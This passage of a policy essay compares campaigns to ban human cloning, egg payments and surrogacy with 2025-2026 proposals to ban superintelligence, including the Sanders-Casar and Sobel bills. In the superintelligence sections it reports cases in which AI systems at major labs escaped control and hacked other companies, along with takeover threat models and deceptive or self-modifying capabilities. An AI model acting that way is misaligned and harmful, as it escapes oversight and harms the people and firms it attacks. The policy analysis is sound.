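Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, and the biologist Stuart Newman testified in 2001 for a House bill to ban all cloning. Norsigian and Newman (2001) admitted in *Ban Human Cloning Right Now* that this put them "on the same side of the issue as antichoice conservatives". The following March, in *Statement of Judy Norsigian*, Norsigian (2002) asked a Senate committee for a narrower ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on research cloning. Unlike most of the religious conservatives, Norsigian supported research on stem cells from embryos left over after IVF.

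Norsigian objected mainly to the demand for women's eggs. One researcher had told Congress that stem cells might provide 1.7 million treatments a year. If each patient's cells took three to five eggs to produce, scientists would need between five and eight million eggs a year, and Norsigian expected poor women to supply most of them. Because her objection rested on a forecast, a moratorium suited it better than a permanent ban. The forecast turned out to be wrong, because scientists soon learned to make similar cells from skin.

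Both camps also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban that covered only the transfer of cloned embryos to a womb. In *Testimony of Mr. Andrew Kimbrell* (2002), Kimbrell, who had worked with environmental, consumer and women's health groups, compared such a ban to fighting drugs by banning some uses while encouraging mass production for others.

Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that supports abortion rights, was less committed to the alliance. In *Embryo Cloning and Beyond*, Darnovsky (2002) called research cloning "a divisive issue of secondary concern" and would have accepted it under British-style regulation. Darnovsky's main concern was the genetic design of children. At the time, the most likely method was to alter stem cells from an IVF embryo, select a cell with the desired change, and transfer its nucleus to an egg whose own nucleus had been removed.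 Cloning was therefore a step towards designer babies, even though the child would not be a copy of any existing person. Gene editing has since made that step unnecessary, as He Jiankui showed by editing embryos directly.

### The votes in Congress

On 31 July 2001, the House of Representatives passed a bill by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, to ban all human cloning. *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*, from the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, reports that all members opposed cloning to produce children but disagreed widely about cloning for research. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would have put a ten-year ban on cloning to start a pregnancy and required researchers who cloned embryos to register with the government.

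| House vote | What the bill would ban | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001, Weldon | All human cloning | 265 | 162 |
| July 2001, Greenwood | Cloning to start a pregnancy | 178 | 249 |
| February 2003, Weldon | All human cloning | 241 | 155 |
| February 2003, Greenwood | Cloning to start a pregnancy | 164 | 237 |
| June 2007, DeGette | Cloning to start a pregnancy | 204 | 213 |

The total ban had support from both parties, but the Democratic share shrank. In 2001, 63 Democrats and 200 Republicans voted for Weldon's bill, according to a tally by Human Life Action, an anti-abortion group. ProPublica's *House Vote 39* lists 42 Democrats in favour in 2003, though more members were absent.

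The Senate never voted on either kind of cloning ban. In June 2002 it was about evenly divided between a total ban from Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and a narrower one from the Democrats Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein. About a dozen senators were undecided, and neither side had the 60 votes it would probably need to end debate.

California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* describes how the attempt collapsed. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, offered votes on both bills, starting with Brownback's. Brownback refused because he feared that if his total ban lost, its supporters would vote for the narrower bill to pass some restriction.

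Some senators suggested a two-year moratorium on research cloning instead. Abate (2002), in *Congress Debates Cloning's Two Branches*, reports that Feinstein's spokesman rejected the idea because it would stop medical research, while Weldon called a moratorium "an empty gesture". A moratorium was close to what Norsigian and Darnovsky wanted, but neither of the larger camps needed their support enough to accept one.

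After Democrats won control of the House, Diana DeGette of Colorado brought the narrower ban to a vote in 2007. The procedure required a two-thirds majority, but the bill got less than half the votes. ProPublica's *House Vote 439* records 182 Republicans against it and 14 in favour. Opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws, because a scientist who had made a cloned embryo could only freeze or destroy it.

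The deadlock over a federal ban hurt opponents of research cloning more than its supporters. Research cloning stayed legal in most states, so its supporters lost little by waiting, while its opponents got no federal ban on research or reproductive cloning. The opponents could reply that a law requiring the destruction of embryos was worse than no law, which is a reasonable position for someone who believes that an embryo is a child. But it means they ranked stopping research cloning above stopping cloned births. Governments that wanted a total ban made the same choice at the UN.

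Different wording might have removed part of their objection. In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, proposed a ban on cloning done with the intent to place the embryo in a womb. His bill would neither have required nor forbidden the destruction of embryos. Congress never adopted it. In 2015 The New Atlantis' *Recommendations* still preferred a total ban, but judged the Kerns approach less objectionable than the usual narrow bill. By then, in the journal's view, the medical case for research cloning was weaker than ever. The hope of cures had split the coalition, which remained divided after much of that hope had faded.

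### Eggs for research

The dispute over eggs produced a more formal alliance. In late 2005 and early 2006, investigators in South Korea exposed the scientist Hwang Woo-suk's cloned stem cells as a fraud. His team had used more than two thousand eggs and pressured some of the women who gave them. In March 2006, on International Women's Day, supporters and opponents of abortion rights launched a campaign called Hands Off Our Ovaries. *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006), from the Center for Bioethics and Culture, reports that the campaign demanded a moratorium on extracting eggs for research until scientists knew enough about the risks for women to give informed consent.

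To collect a woman's eggs, doctors give her hormones that make many eggs ripen at once, then remove them with a needle. The treatment can cause dangerous swelling of the ovaries and, in rare cases, death. Women who supply eggs to infertile couples go through the same procedure, but First Things' *Hands Off Our Ovaries!* explains that the moratorium would not have affected fertility treatment.

The health risk alone can't explain the exemption for IVF. One could argue that a baby is a more certain benefit than a research result, or that research might have required far more eggs. The exemption also helped politically, because a campaign against all egg donation would have lost feminists who support access to IVF. Opponents of abortion could support a limit on research eggs because it would also obstruct research cloning.

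In 2006 Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, used a brochure called "Women's Voices Against Cloning" to campaign against a proposed Missouri amendment protecting stem cell research. The brochure reprinted feminist groups' warnings about egg extraction. In *Groups' focus is safety of egg donors*, Jesudason and Norsigian (2006) objected that they supported most embryonic stem cell research and that Focus on the Family's goals were "diametrically opposed" to theirs. Missouri voters narrowly approved the amendment that November.

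California legislators found a more durable compromise that year by regulating payment without addressing the status of embryos. Deborah Ortiz, a Democrat who supported abortion rights, and George Runner, a conservative Republican, sponsored a law that barred paying women more than their expenses for eggs used in research. The legislature voted to lift the restriction in 2013, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed the bill, writing, "Not everything in life is for sale nor should it be." Brown's objection was closer to a dignity argument than the campaign's concern about informed consent had been.

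In New York, by contrast, the state's stem cell board allowed publicly funded researchers in 2009 to pay women up to $10,000 for their eggs, much as fertility clinics did. Supporters saw no reason to refuse payment for eggs used in research when women were paid for eggs that went to couples. The New Atlantis reports that publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the stem cells that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team made in Oregon in 2013, because the team had paid its egg donors up to $5,000.

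### The campaign to abolish surrogacy

Jennifer Lahl, the spokeswoman for Hands Off Our Ovaries, helped launch Stop Surrogacy Now in 2015. The campaign's supporters included religious conservatives and radical feminists such as the Australian publisher Renate Klein. They wanted to end both paid and unpaid surrogacy.

In March 2023, a hundred lawyers, doctors and other specialists from 75 countries signed the Casablanca Declaration, asking governments to ban surrogacy in all its forms and offering them a draft treaty. The declaration states that surrogacy violates human dignity and turns women and children into commodities. Its best-known spokeswoman, Olivia Maurel, was born to a surrogate and describes herself as a feminist and an atheist. Pope Francis, who called for a universal ban in January 2024, received her that spring.

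In 2025 the campaign gained the support of Reem Alsalem, the UN Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, an independent expert whose recommendations are not binding. *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls* (Alsalem, 2025) called for a treaty banning all surrogacy. Until countries agree on one, Alsalem wants them to copy the Nordic approach to prostitution, which punishes buyers but not the women who sell sex. Governments would prosecute intended parents, clinics and agencies, while surrogates would face no penalty and would get help leaving the business. Under this approach, Cambodia could not have charged the 32 pregnant surrogates it arrested in 2018.

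Alsalem opposes surrogacy on grounds of both dignity and harm. Her report cites evidence that surrogates are usually poorer than the intended parents, that agencies keep most of the money, and that babies born through surrogacy are more often premature. Regulation could reduce some of these harms, so the case for banning even unpaid surrogacy depends heavily on the claim that surrogacy treats women as instruments. Alsalem argues that a surrogate's consent cannot justify this treatment, just as consent cannot justify slavery, organ sales or trafficking.

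The comparison with trafficking is weaker than the report suggests. Under the UN's trafficking protocol, an adult's consent is irrelevant only if the trafficker used means such as force, deception or the abuse of a vulnerable position. Some surrogacy arrangements involve such means, but opponents still have to show that all of them do. Alsalem also warns that surrogate-born children face a greater psychological risk, but admits there is little long-term research. A small British study led by the psychologist Susan Golombok followed such children to age 20 and found them as well adjusted as children conceived naturally.

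Feminists disagreed about the report. The Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, a feminist organisation, applauded it (CATW, 2025). Critics argued that a complete ban could hurt the women it was meant to protect, according to *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (IPS, 2025). The sociologist Amrita Pande, who had interviewed surrogates in India, made a similar case in 2016 when the Indian government proposed to outlaw commercial surrogacy. She wanted the law to treat surrogates as workers with enforceable rights. Her argument appeals to dignity as empowerment, and it is hardest to answer for feminists who tell the state to respect a woman's decisions about pregnancy. Abolitionists reply that a woman's right to end her own pregnancy does not give other people the right to pay her to carry one for them.

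Anti-abortion groups welcomed the report. C-Fam's *Human rights expert wants surrogacy ended* covered it favourably, and SPUC's *UN report calls for the worldwide criminalisation of surrogacy* describes Alsalem promoting it at a UN event hosted by Italy. The report cites submissions from CATW and ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation. These allies can work together on surrogacy as long as the proposal leaves out abortion and the status of embryos. Same-sex parenting is harder to avoid, because Alsalem would let a biological father's partner adopt the child when that is in the child's interests, and does not exclude male couples. Governments that oppose adoption by gay men may reject that part.

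Negotiators would also have to decide whether a treaty should ban all surrogacy or only commercial surrogacy. Britain, Canada and Australia permit unpaid surrogacy, so they would be unlikely to join a treaty that banned it. They might accept a ban on commercial surrogacy alone, but campaigners who think all surrogacy violates dignity would then have to support a treaty that allowed the unpaid kind.

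## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit, and on what ground

The coalition that called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 was broader than the alliances against cloning and surrogacy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of the best-known signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired US military chief Mike Mullen, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

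### The 2025 statement

The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and controllably.

This is a moratorium, with conditions close to those Lo's group proposed for cloning in 2010. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

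Some signatories had other objections. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wanted AI that "serves dignity and justice". The statement's introduction lists loss of dignity among people's concerns, but dignity is not part of either condition for lifting the ban. A signatory who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself has therefore endorsed a text that would permit it once scientists and the public were satisfied.

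The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said developers should wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable. These respondents support a risk-based ban. The question doesn't measure how many of them would still object once scientists agreed.

### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The President's Council on Bioethics had recommended the same combination of a permanent ban and a pause for cloning in 2002.

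Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive ability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system can meet the first criterion without being dangerous.

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a less capable system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six such traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the list also includes the capacity to automate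 AI research or greatly accelerate it.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, because the criminal penalties also cover recklessness.

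Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called it a profound mistake that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and cost savings for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

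### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill. The draft text has three purposes: to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to make progress towards an international ban.

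The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security by neutralising, displacing, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could face life imprisonment, as could anyone who deployed or operated one, or who automated AI research to a substantial extent without human approval at each main stage. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the conviction was for superintelligence itself, the court would also have to order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it.

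A developer charged with intentional development could not argue in defence that the work was meant to produce benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. Work done entirely abroad would not be an offence. France and Italy, by contrast, prosecute their citizens for cloning or surrogacy in other countries.

The government refused to back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider it the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

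The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a backbench debate six days later as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs had apparently not debated the bill on the 13th. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In early December 2026, neither the British bill nor the American one was close to passing.

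### Permanent bans based on risk

Neither bill sets a condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence, but the sponsors of both argue mainly that humans could lose control of it. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and compared it to a rogue power stationed inside Britain's data centres. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described similar incidents to Parliament the day before Sobel introduced his bill (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

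These incidents are evidence of danger. If engineers learned to prevent them and showed that their methods would work on much more capable systems, the sponsors would lose their main reason for the ban, although the statute would stay in force. Both bans are therefore largely risk-based by the safety test.

Some supporters' statements fit this reading. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, which leaves open whether better methods might work. He also cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill thought a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

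The British definition makes the test harder to apply. A system too weak to overcome the army and police would not be superintelligence under the bill, but one with that power would be illegal even if it reliably obeyed its operators. A legislator could defend that result by citing risks rather than dignity, because a criminal might steal the system, a minister might misuse it, or its obedience might fail.

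Sanders also gave a reason that has little to do with safety. He said the people of the world should determine humanity's future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". This argument is about consent, so it would no longer apply if the public freely decided to build superintelligence.

### Two arguments from dignity

Supporters of a ban that would remain even if superintelligence were proven safe need an objection to a superintelligence that harms nobody and follows instructions. Two arguments look promising.

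#### An unchosen superior

One could argue that superintelligence would rule people who had not chosen it, reducing adults to the position of children. Kass's charge of benevolent despotism and Habermas's worry about roles that can never be reversed both apply even to an AI that governs well, because its subjects would not govern themselves, even if they were healthy and rich.

If a superintelligence is obedient, however, whoever gives it orders is the one who governs. When that is one company or one dictator, everyone else has good reason to object, but their objection is to who holds power, and putting the system under accountable public control would largely address it.

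A supporter of the ban could reply that the system's obedience would become a formality. If its advice were nearly always better than anyone else's, officials would approve plans they could not understand, and voters would have little left to decide. This may well happen, but it is a forecast. The reply also includes a claim that does not depend on a forecast, which is that people ought to use their own judgement even when they would prefer not to. This is dignity as constraint, and it would also count against a patient who follows a doctor's orders without understanding them. The supporter therefore needs a further reason why deference to the system calls for a criminal law.

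Being surpassed does not in itself violate dignity. If dignity does not depend on talent, something more talented can't reduce it. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), a reply to critics of human enhancement such as Kass and Annas, makes the related argument that enhanced "posthumans" could have full moral status without taking any away from ordinary people. Societies already contain people of very different strength and intelligence, and laws and institutions keep the more able from enslaving the rest.

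Bostrom was writing about enhanced people, and the second half of his reply applies poorly to machines. Laws restrain gifted people partly because no gifted person can overpower everyone else, but a superintelligence might be able to. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a machine could destroy humanity. He answers the charge that a superior being would be an affront to human dignity, but his answer doesn't show that such a being would be safe.

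Kass objected that cloning would manufacture a person for someone else's purposes. Designing a superintelligence to obey people would resemble this if it had moral status, which could support a dignity-based ban for the machine's sake. The sponsors of the two bills do not make this argument, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have moral status.

#### A judge that cannot recognise a person

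The other argument is that decisions about people would pass to something that cannot recognise them as people. A judge who sends someone to prison knows what it means to lose years of one's life. On this view, even a machine that sentenced more fairly than any judge would wrong the people it sentenced, because defendants are owed a decision from someone who understands that loss.

This objection passes the safety test, but it does not require a ban on superintelligence. An obedient system makes only the decisions that people give it, so a legislature could bar it from sentencing defendants and still allow laboratories to use it to search for new medicines. The objection also does not depend on how capable the system is. A simple formula that scores defendants cannot recognise them either, and a superintelligence might come closer to understanding them.

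### Dignity in existing rules on AI

European law already bans some uses of AI, partly on grounds of dignity. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally banned eight practices. According to the preamble, manipulative, exploitative and controlling uses of AI contradict European values, including respect for human dignity. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

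Not all of the practices pass the safety test. The ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators justified this ban partly by doubting that the technology works, and better technology would weaken that reason.

The ban on social scoring comes closer to being based on dignity. It forbids treating people badly because of their behaviour in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did, even if the score is accurate. The Act also forbids predicting solely from a profile or personality traits that someone will commit a crime, since the authorities should judge people on what they have done. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places had exceptions from the start, for example to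 find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

Diplomats have debated a more direct version of the argument about recognition in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoriums on such weapons. He was concerned about mistakes and accountability, but also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. He argued that if it is, no degree of technical competence could justify using these weapons.

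The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons morally repugnant. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower rule that would ban those that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the rest.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. His argument counters a risk-based case for a ban, but doesn't address Heyns's moral question. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher challenged the moral case itself. He doubted that death by an autonomous weapon violates dignity more than death by other weapons, such as an artillery shell, which doesn't recognise its victim either. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, concluded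 in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advised campaigners to rely on a wider range of arguments.

Heyns's side can answer that someone decided to fire the shell and can be held responsible for it. But that answer supports a rule that a human must make the decision to kill, and an army could follow that rule while using a superintelligence to plan its supply routes.

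### A threshold on a scale

The birth of a cloned person is a single event. A DNA test can show whether it has happened, and nobody clones a person by accident. Legislators have had trouble covering every method, as the British government found in 2001, but they knew what result they wanted to prevent.

Superintelligence has no such moment, because AI systems improve gradually and unevenly. A definition therefore has to specify whose ability counts as human, on how many tasks, and by how wide a margin AI must exceed it. The 2025 statement refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026 set a much lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president thought might qualify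 as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' first definition might therefore have covered a product already available. By the time they unveiled the bill, the definition covered only systems that exceed human ability.

A developer may also build a prohibited system without knowing it, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. Both bills therefore punish recklessness. The British definition is especially hard to check in advance, because officials would not let a system try to defeat the police and army. They would have to infer its power from lesser abilities, so both bills restrict precursors.

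In November 2026 Del Schlangen objected in Reason that the American list of precursors would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers automating research, with no such qualification.

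Schlangen is probably right, judging by the wording he quotes. The sponsors might answer that they meant to include current systems, since their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But some of these capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can find security flaws to repair them can usually find them for an attacker too. A ban this wide would also no longer be pre-emptive, because it would take working products away from companies and their customers.

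The British draft is more lenient toward existing systems, which would generally remain legal to run. But it would make it a crime to work on materially improving certain skills, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money without meaningful human direction. Whether an improvement was material would depend on what an expert in testing AI would conclude from the evidence. Developers could face life imprisonment under this test, so they would want a clearer one.

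Mary Warnock avoided this kind of dispute about embryos by setting a limit in days. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though it regulates such models rather than banning them. Inspectors could use a data centre's records to check compliance with such a limit. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so legislators would have to keep lowering the limit to prohibit the same ability.

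## The argument from cloning to superintelligence

People who want to stop superintelligence often cite human cloning as proof that humanity can turn down a technology. They argue that if moral disapproval kept scientists from cloning people, it could also keep companies from building superintelligence.

### Who draws the comparison

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, counts the bioengineering of humans among the activities that governments have already limited. He adds that no army has raised cloned soldiers, although this is probably possible. He concedes that armies chose not to do so, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great". In his view, the United States and China would each have to conclude that a superintelligence would take power away from them.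 He proposes a moratorium that would end once people knew how to build such systems safely.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, lists cloning among technologies that people have slowed on purpose. It also lists genetic tests sold directly to American consumers, which regulators held up only from 2013 to 2017. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman gives cloning as a positive example of a red line, but warns that prohibition may drive a technology underground or offshore.

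According to *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning "established a crucial global norm" to protect human dignity. This claim gives the declaration too much credit, because it is non-binding and fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it.

#### Warnock in the House of Lords

The British Conservative peer Baroness Harding has suggested a different precedent from reproductive medicine, Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research. She offered it as a model on 26 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In a debate on 8 January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she had said she understood the fear that technologists would go elsewhere if Britain legislated.

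Three days later Lord Hunt, who as a health minister had taken the 2001 cloning ban through the Lords, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he repeated Harding's point, saying that Warnock had proposed the fourteen-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and so had settled the moral question before the technology arrived. He also thought her rules had given British embryo research a competitive advantage.

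Hunt's figure of two days is too low, since a British team had grown human embryos for about five days by 1971. IVF was also already possible when Warnock's committee set a standard for it, contrary to Hunt's suggestion. Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was about four when the committee began work. But Hunt was right that the limit came long before anyone could grow an embryo long enough to reach it.

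The Warnock committee is an odd model for a ban, however, because it wanted to legalise embryo research. If Parliament treated AI the same way, it would license development up to a limit and then face pressure to move the limit once companies reached it, as happened with embryos. Companies are probably much closer to superintelligence than embryologists in 1984 were to keeping an embryo alive in the lab for fourteen days.

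Several peers doubted that a moratorium would work. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and preferred Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted a moratorium but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham pointed out that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though making them requires huge, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West building it. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not take up the idea of a moratorium and said that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI at the point of use.

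#### A question about clones

The most direct exchange about cloning took place online in 2023. The researcher Matthew Barnett had argued that an indefinite pause on AI would probably require a worldwide police state, and one reader asked him how many human clones had ever been born in a world without one. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes and disputes Barnett's claim.

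Barnett replied that several well-funded companies were already trying to build human-level AI, which he didn't think had ever been true of cloning. He expected the payoff from AI to be larger than that from cloning and to come sooner. A developer who succeeded once could copy the software, whereas a cloner would have to start again with each child. Barnett also thought a taboo would be harder to create, because few people feel disgust at a chatbot and because the chips that run it are also used for video games. His critic answered that a ban would only need to cover very large collections of chips, and that disgust might come once robots began to take people's jobs.

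### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from cloning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists could have cloned a person, and people wanted them to.
2. Moral prohibition stopped them.
3. Superintelligence resembles cloning in the ways that made the prohibition work.
4. A moral prohibition on superintelligence could therefore last.

A more modest argument needs none of these premises. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* recounts how the WIRED writers who thought cloning inevitable argued that a rogue private laboratory, or perhaps China, would do it if the American government would not pay for it. People now say much the same about superintelligence. The earlier prediction has failed so far, so "someone will build it anyway" is not a sufficient reason to give up on a ban. But this does not show that a ban would succeed, because cloning may have stalled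 for reasons that had little to do with law or morality.

### Why nobody cloned a person

The first premise is weak on both counts. Scientists can make cloned human embryos, but nobody has shown that cloning can produce a healthy child. According to The New Atlantis, about one in five cloned embryos in the 2013 human experiments reached the five-day stage. As of 2010, only 1 to 3 percent of cloned animal embryos transferred to a womb led to a live birth.

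Few people seem to have wanted a clone either. The British stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?* that nobody has really suggested a good reason to make one. Splitting an IVF embryo in two is a simpler way to produce genetically identical children. An article from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, calls this "simple, safe and easy", but its author did not know of anyone who had done it on purpose. Apparently no couple has wanted to use it to have twins of different ages, though this is evidence about only part of the demand for cloning, since splitting cannot copy an adult or a child who has died.

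Cloned soldiers are an even weaker example of restraint, because practical reasons are enough to explain why armies have not tried to produce them. An army that cloned its best soldier would have to wait about eighteen years for a recruit who might not want to fight, when it could enlist an adult immediately.

The second premise is hardly stronger. In *'A real mystery'*, Greely (2020) points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, and that reprogrammed stem cells removed one reason to perfect the technique.

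A defender of the second premise could reply that disapproval helped keep cloning difficult. Hardly any respectable scientists tried to make cloned human pregnancies work, so the technique never became safe, and its dangers then justified further disapproval. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, found this pattern in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and they have blocked even small experiments that might show it. If cloning followed the same pattern, moral opposition mattered more than the number of statutes suggests. But the opposition worked by discouraging early research, and AI passed that stage years ago.

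### How the cases compare

The third premise needs a wider comparison, because cloning is only one of several practices that governments have banned on moral grounds.

| | Reproductive cloning | Gene-edited babies | Kidney sales | Surrogacy | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Very weak | Few couples with a medical need; perhaps many who want enhancement | Very strong | Strong | Strong among developers, investors and governments |
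| Substitutes | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | Embryo testing, for most couples | Dialysis; too few donated kidneys | Adoption, but without a genetic tie | Less capable AI, for many uses |
| Profits on the way | Small, from cloned animals | Some, from treating existing patients | Not needed, since each sale pays at once | Not needed, since each birth pays at once | $17 billion in sales in one quarter at one company |
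| Visibility of a breach | Low without a DNA test | Low without a DNA test | Moderate, since patients need aftercare | High, since the child needs papers | High for a large training site, low for what a model can do |
| Host countries | Many without a ban, none seeking the business | Very few | Iran, for Iranians; illegal clinics elsewhere | Several | The United States and China among others |
| State rivalry | None | Little | None | None | Intense |
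| Outcome | No verified clone | Births in China, then prison for the scientist | Illegal trade continues | Trade moves abroad | No ban in force |

Superintelligence resembles cloning mainly in that nobody has built it yet. It is closer to surrogacy in demand and in the number of countries willing to host it. Superintelligence is the only practice in the table that involves serious rivalry between states. The ban on blinding lasers also involved rival armies, but the weapon they gave up had few advantages over the ones they kept.

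The difference in profits may matter most. A company trying to clone people would earn little until it delivered a healthy child. An AI company can sell each model it builds on the way to superintelligence and use those sales to attract money for the next one. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, but its revenue shows how much customers will pay for systems well short of superintelligence. OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, says that 1.2 billion people use its products each week.

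Aguirre draws a different lesson from the value of existing AI, which is that people would lose fairly little from a ban if systems short of superintelligence can provide most of what they want. He notes that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. In the Lords, Lord Patel had cited protein research as a reason not to hold AI back, but a limit on the largest systems would not affect a program like AlphaFold.

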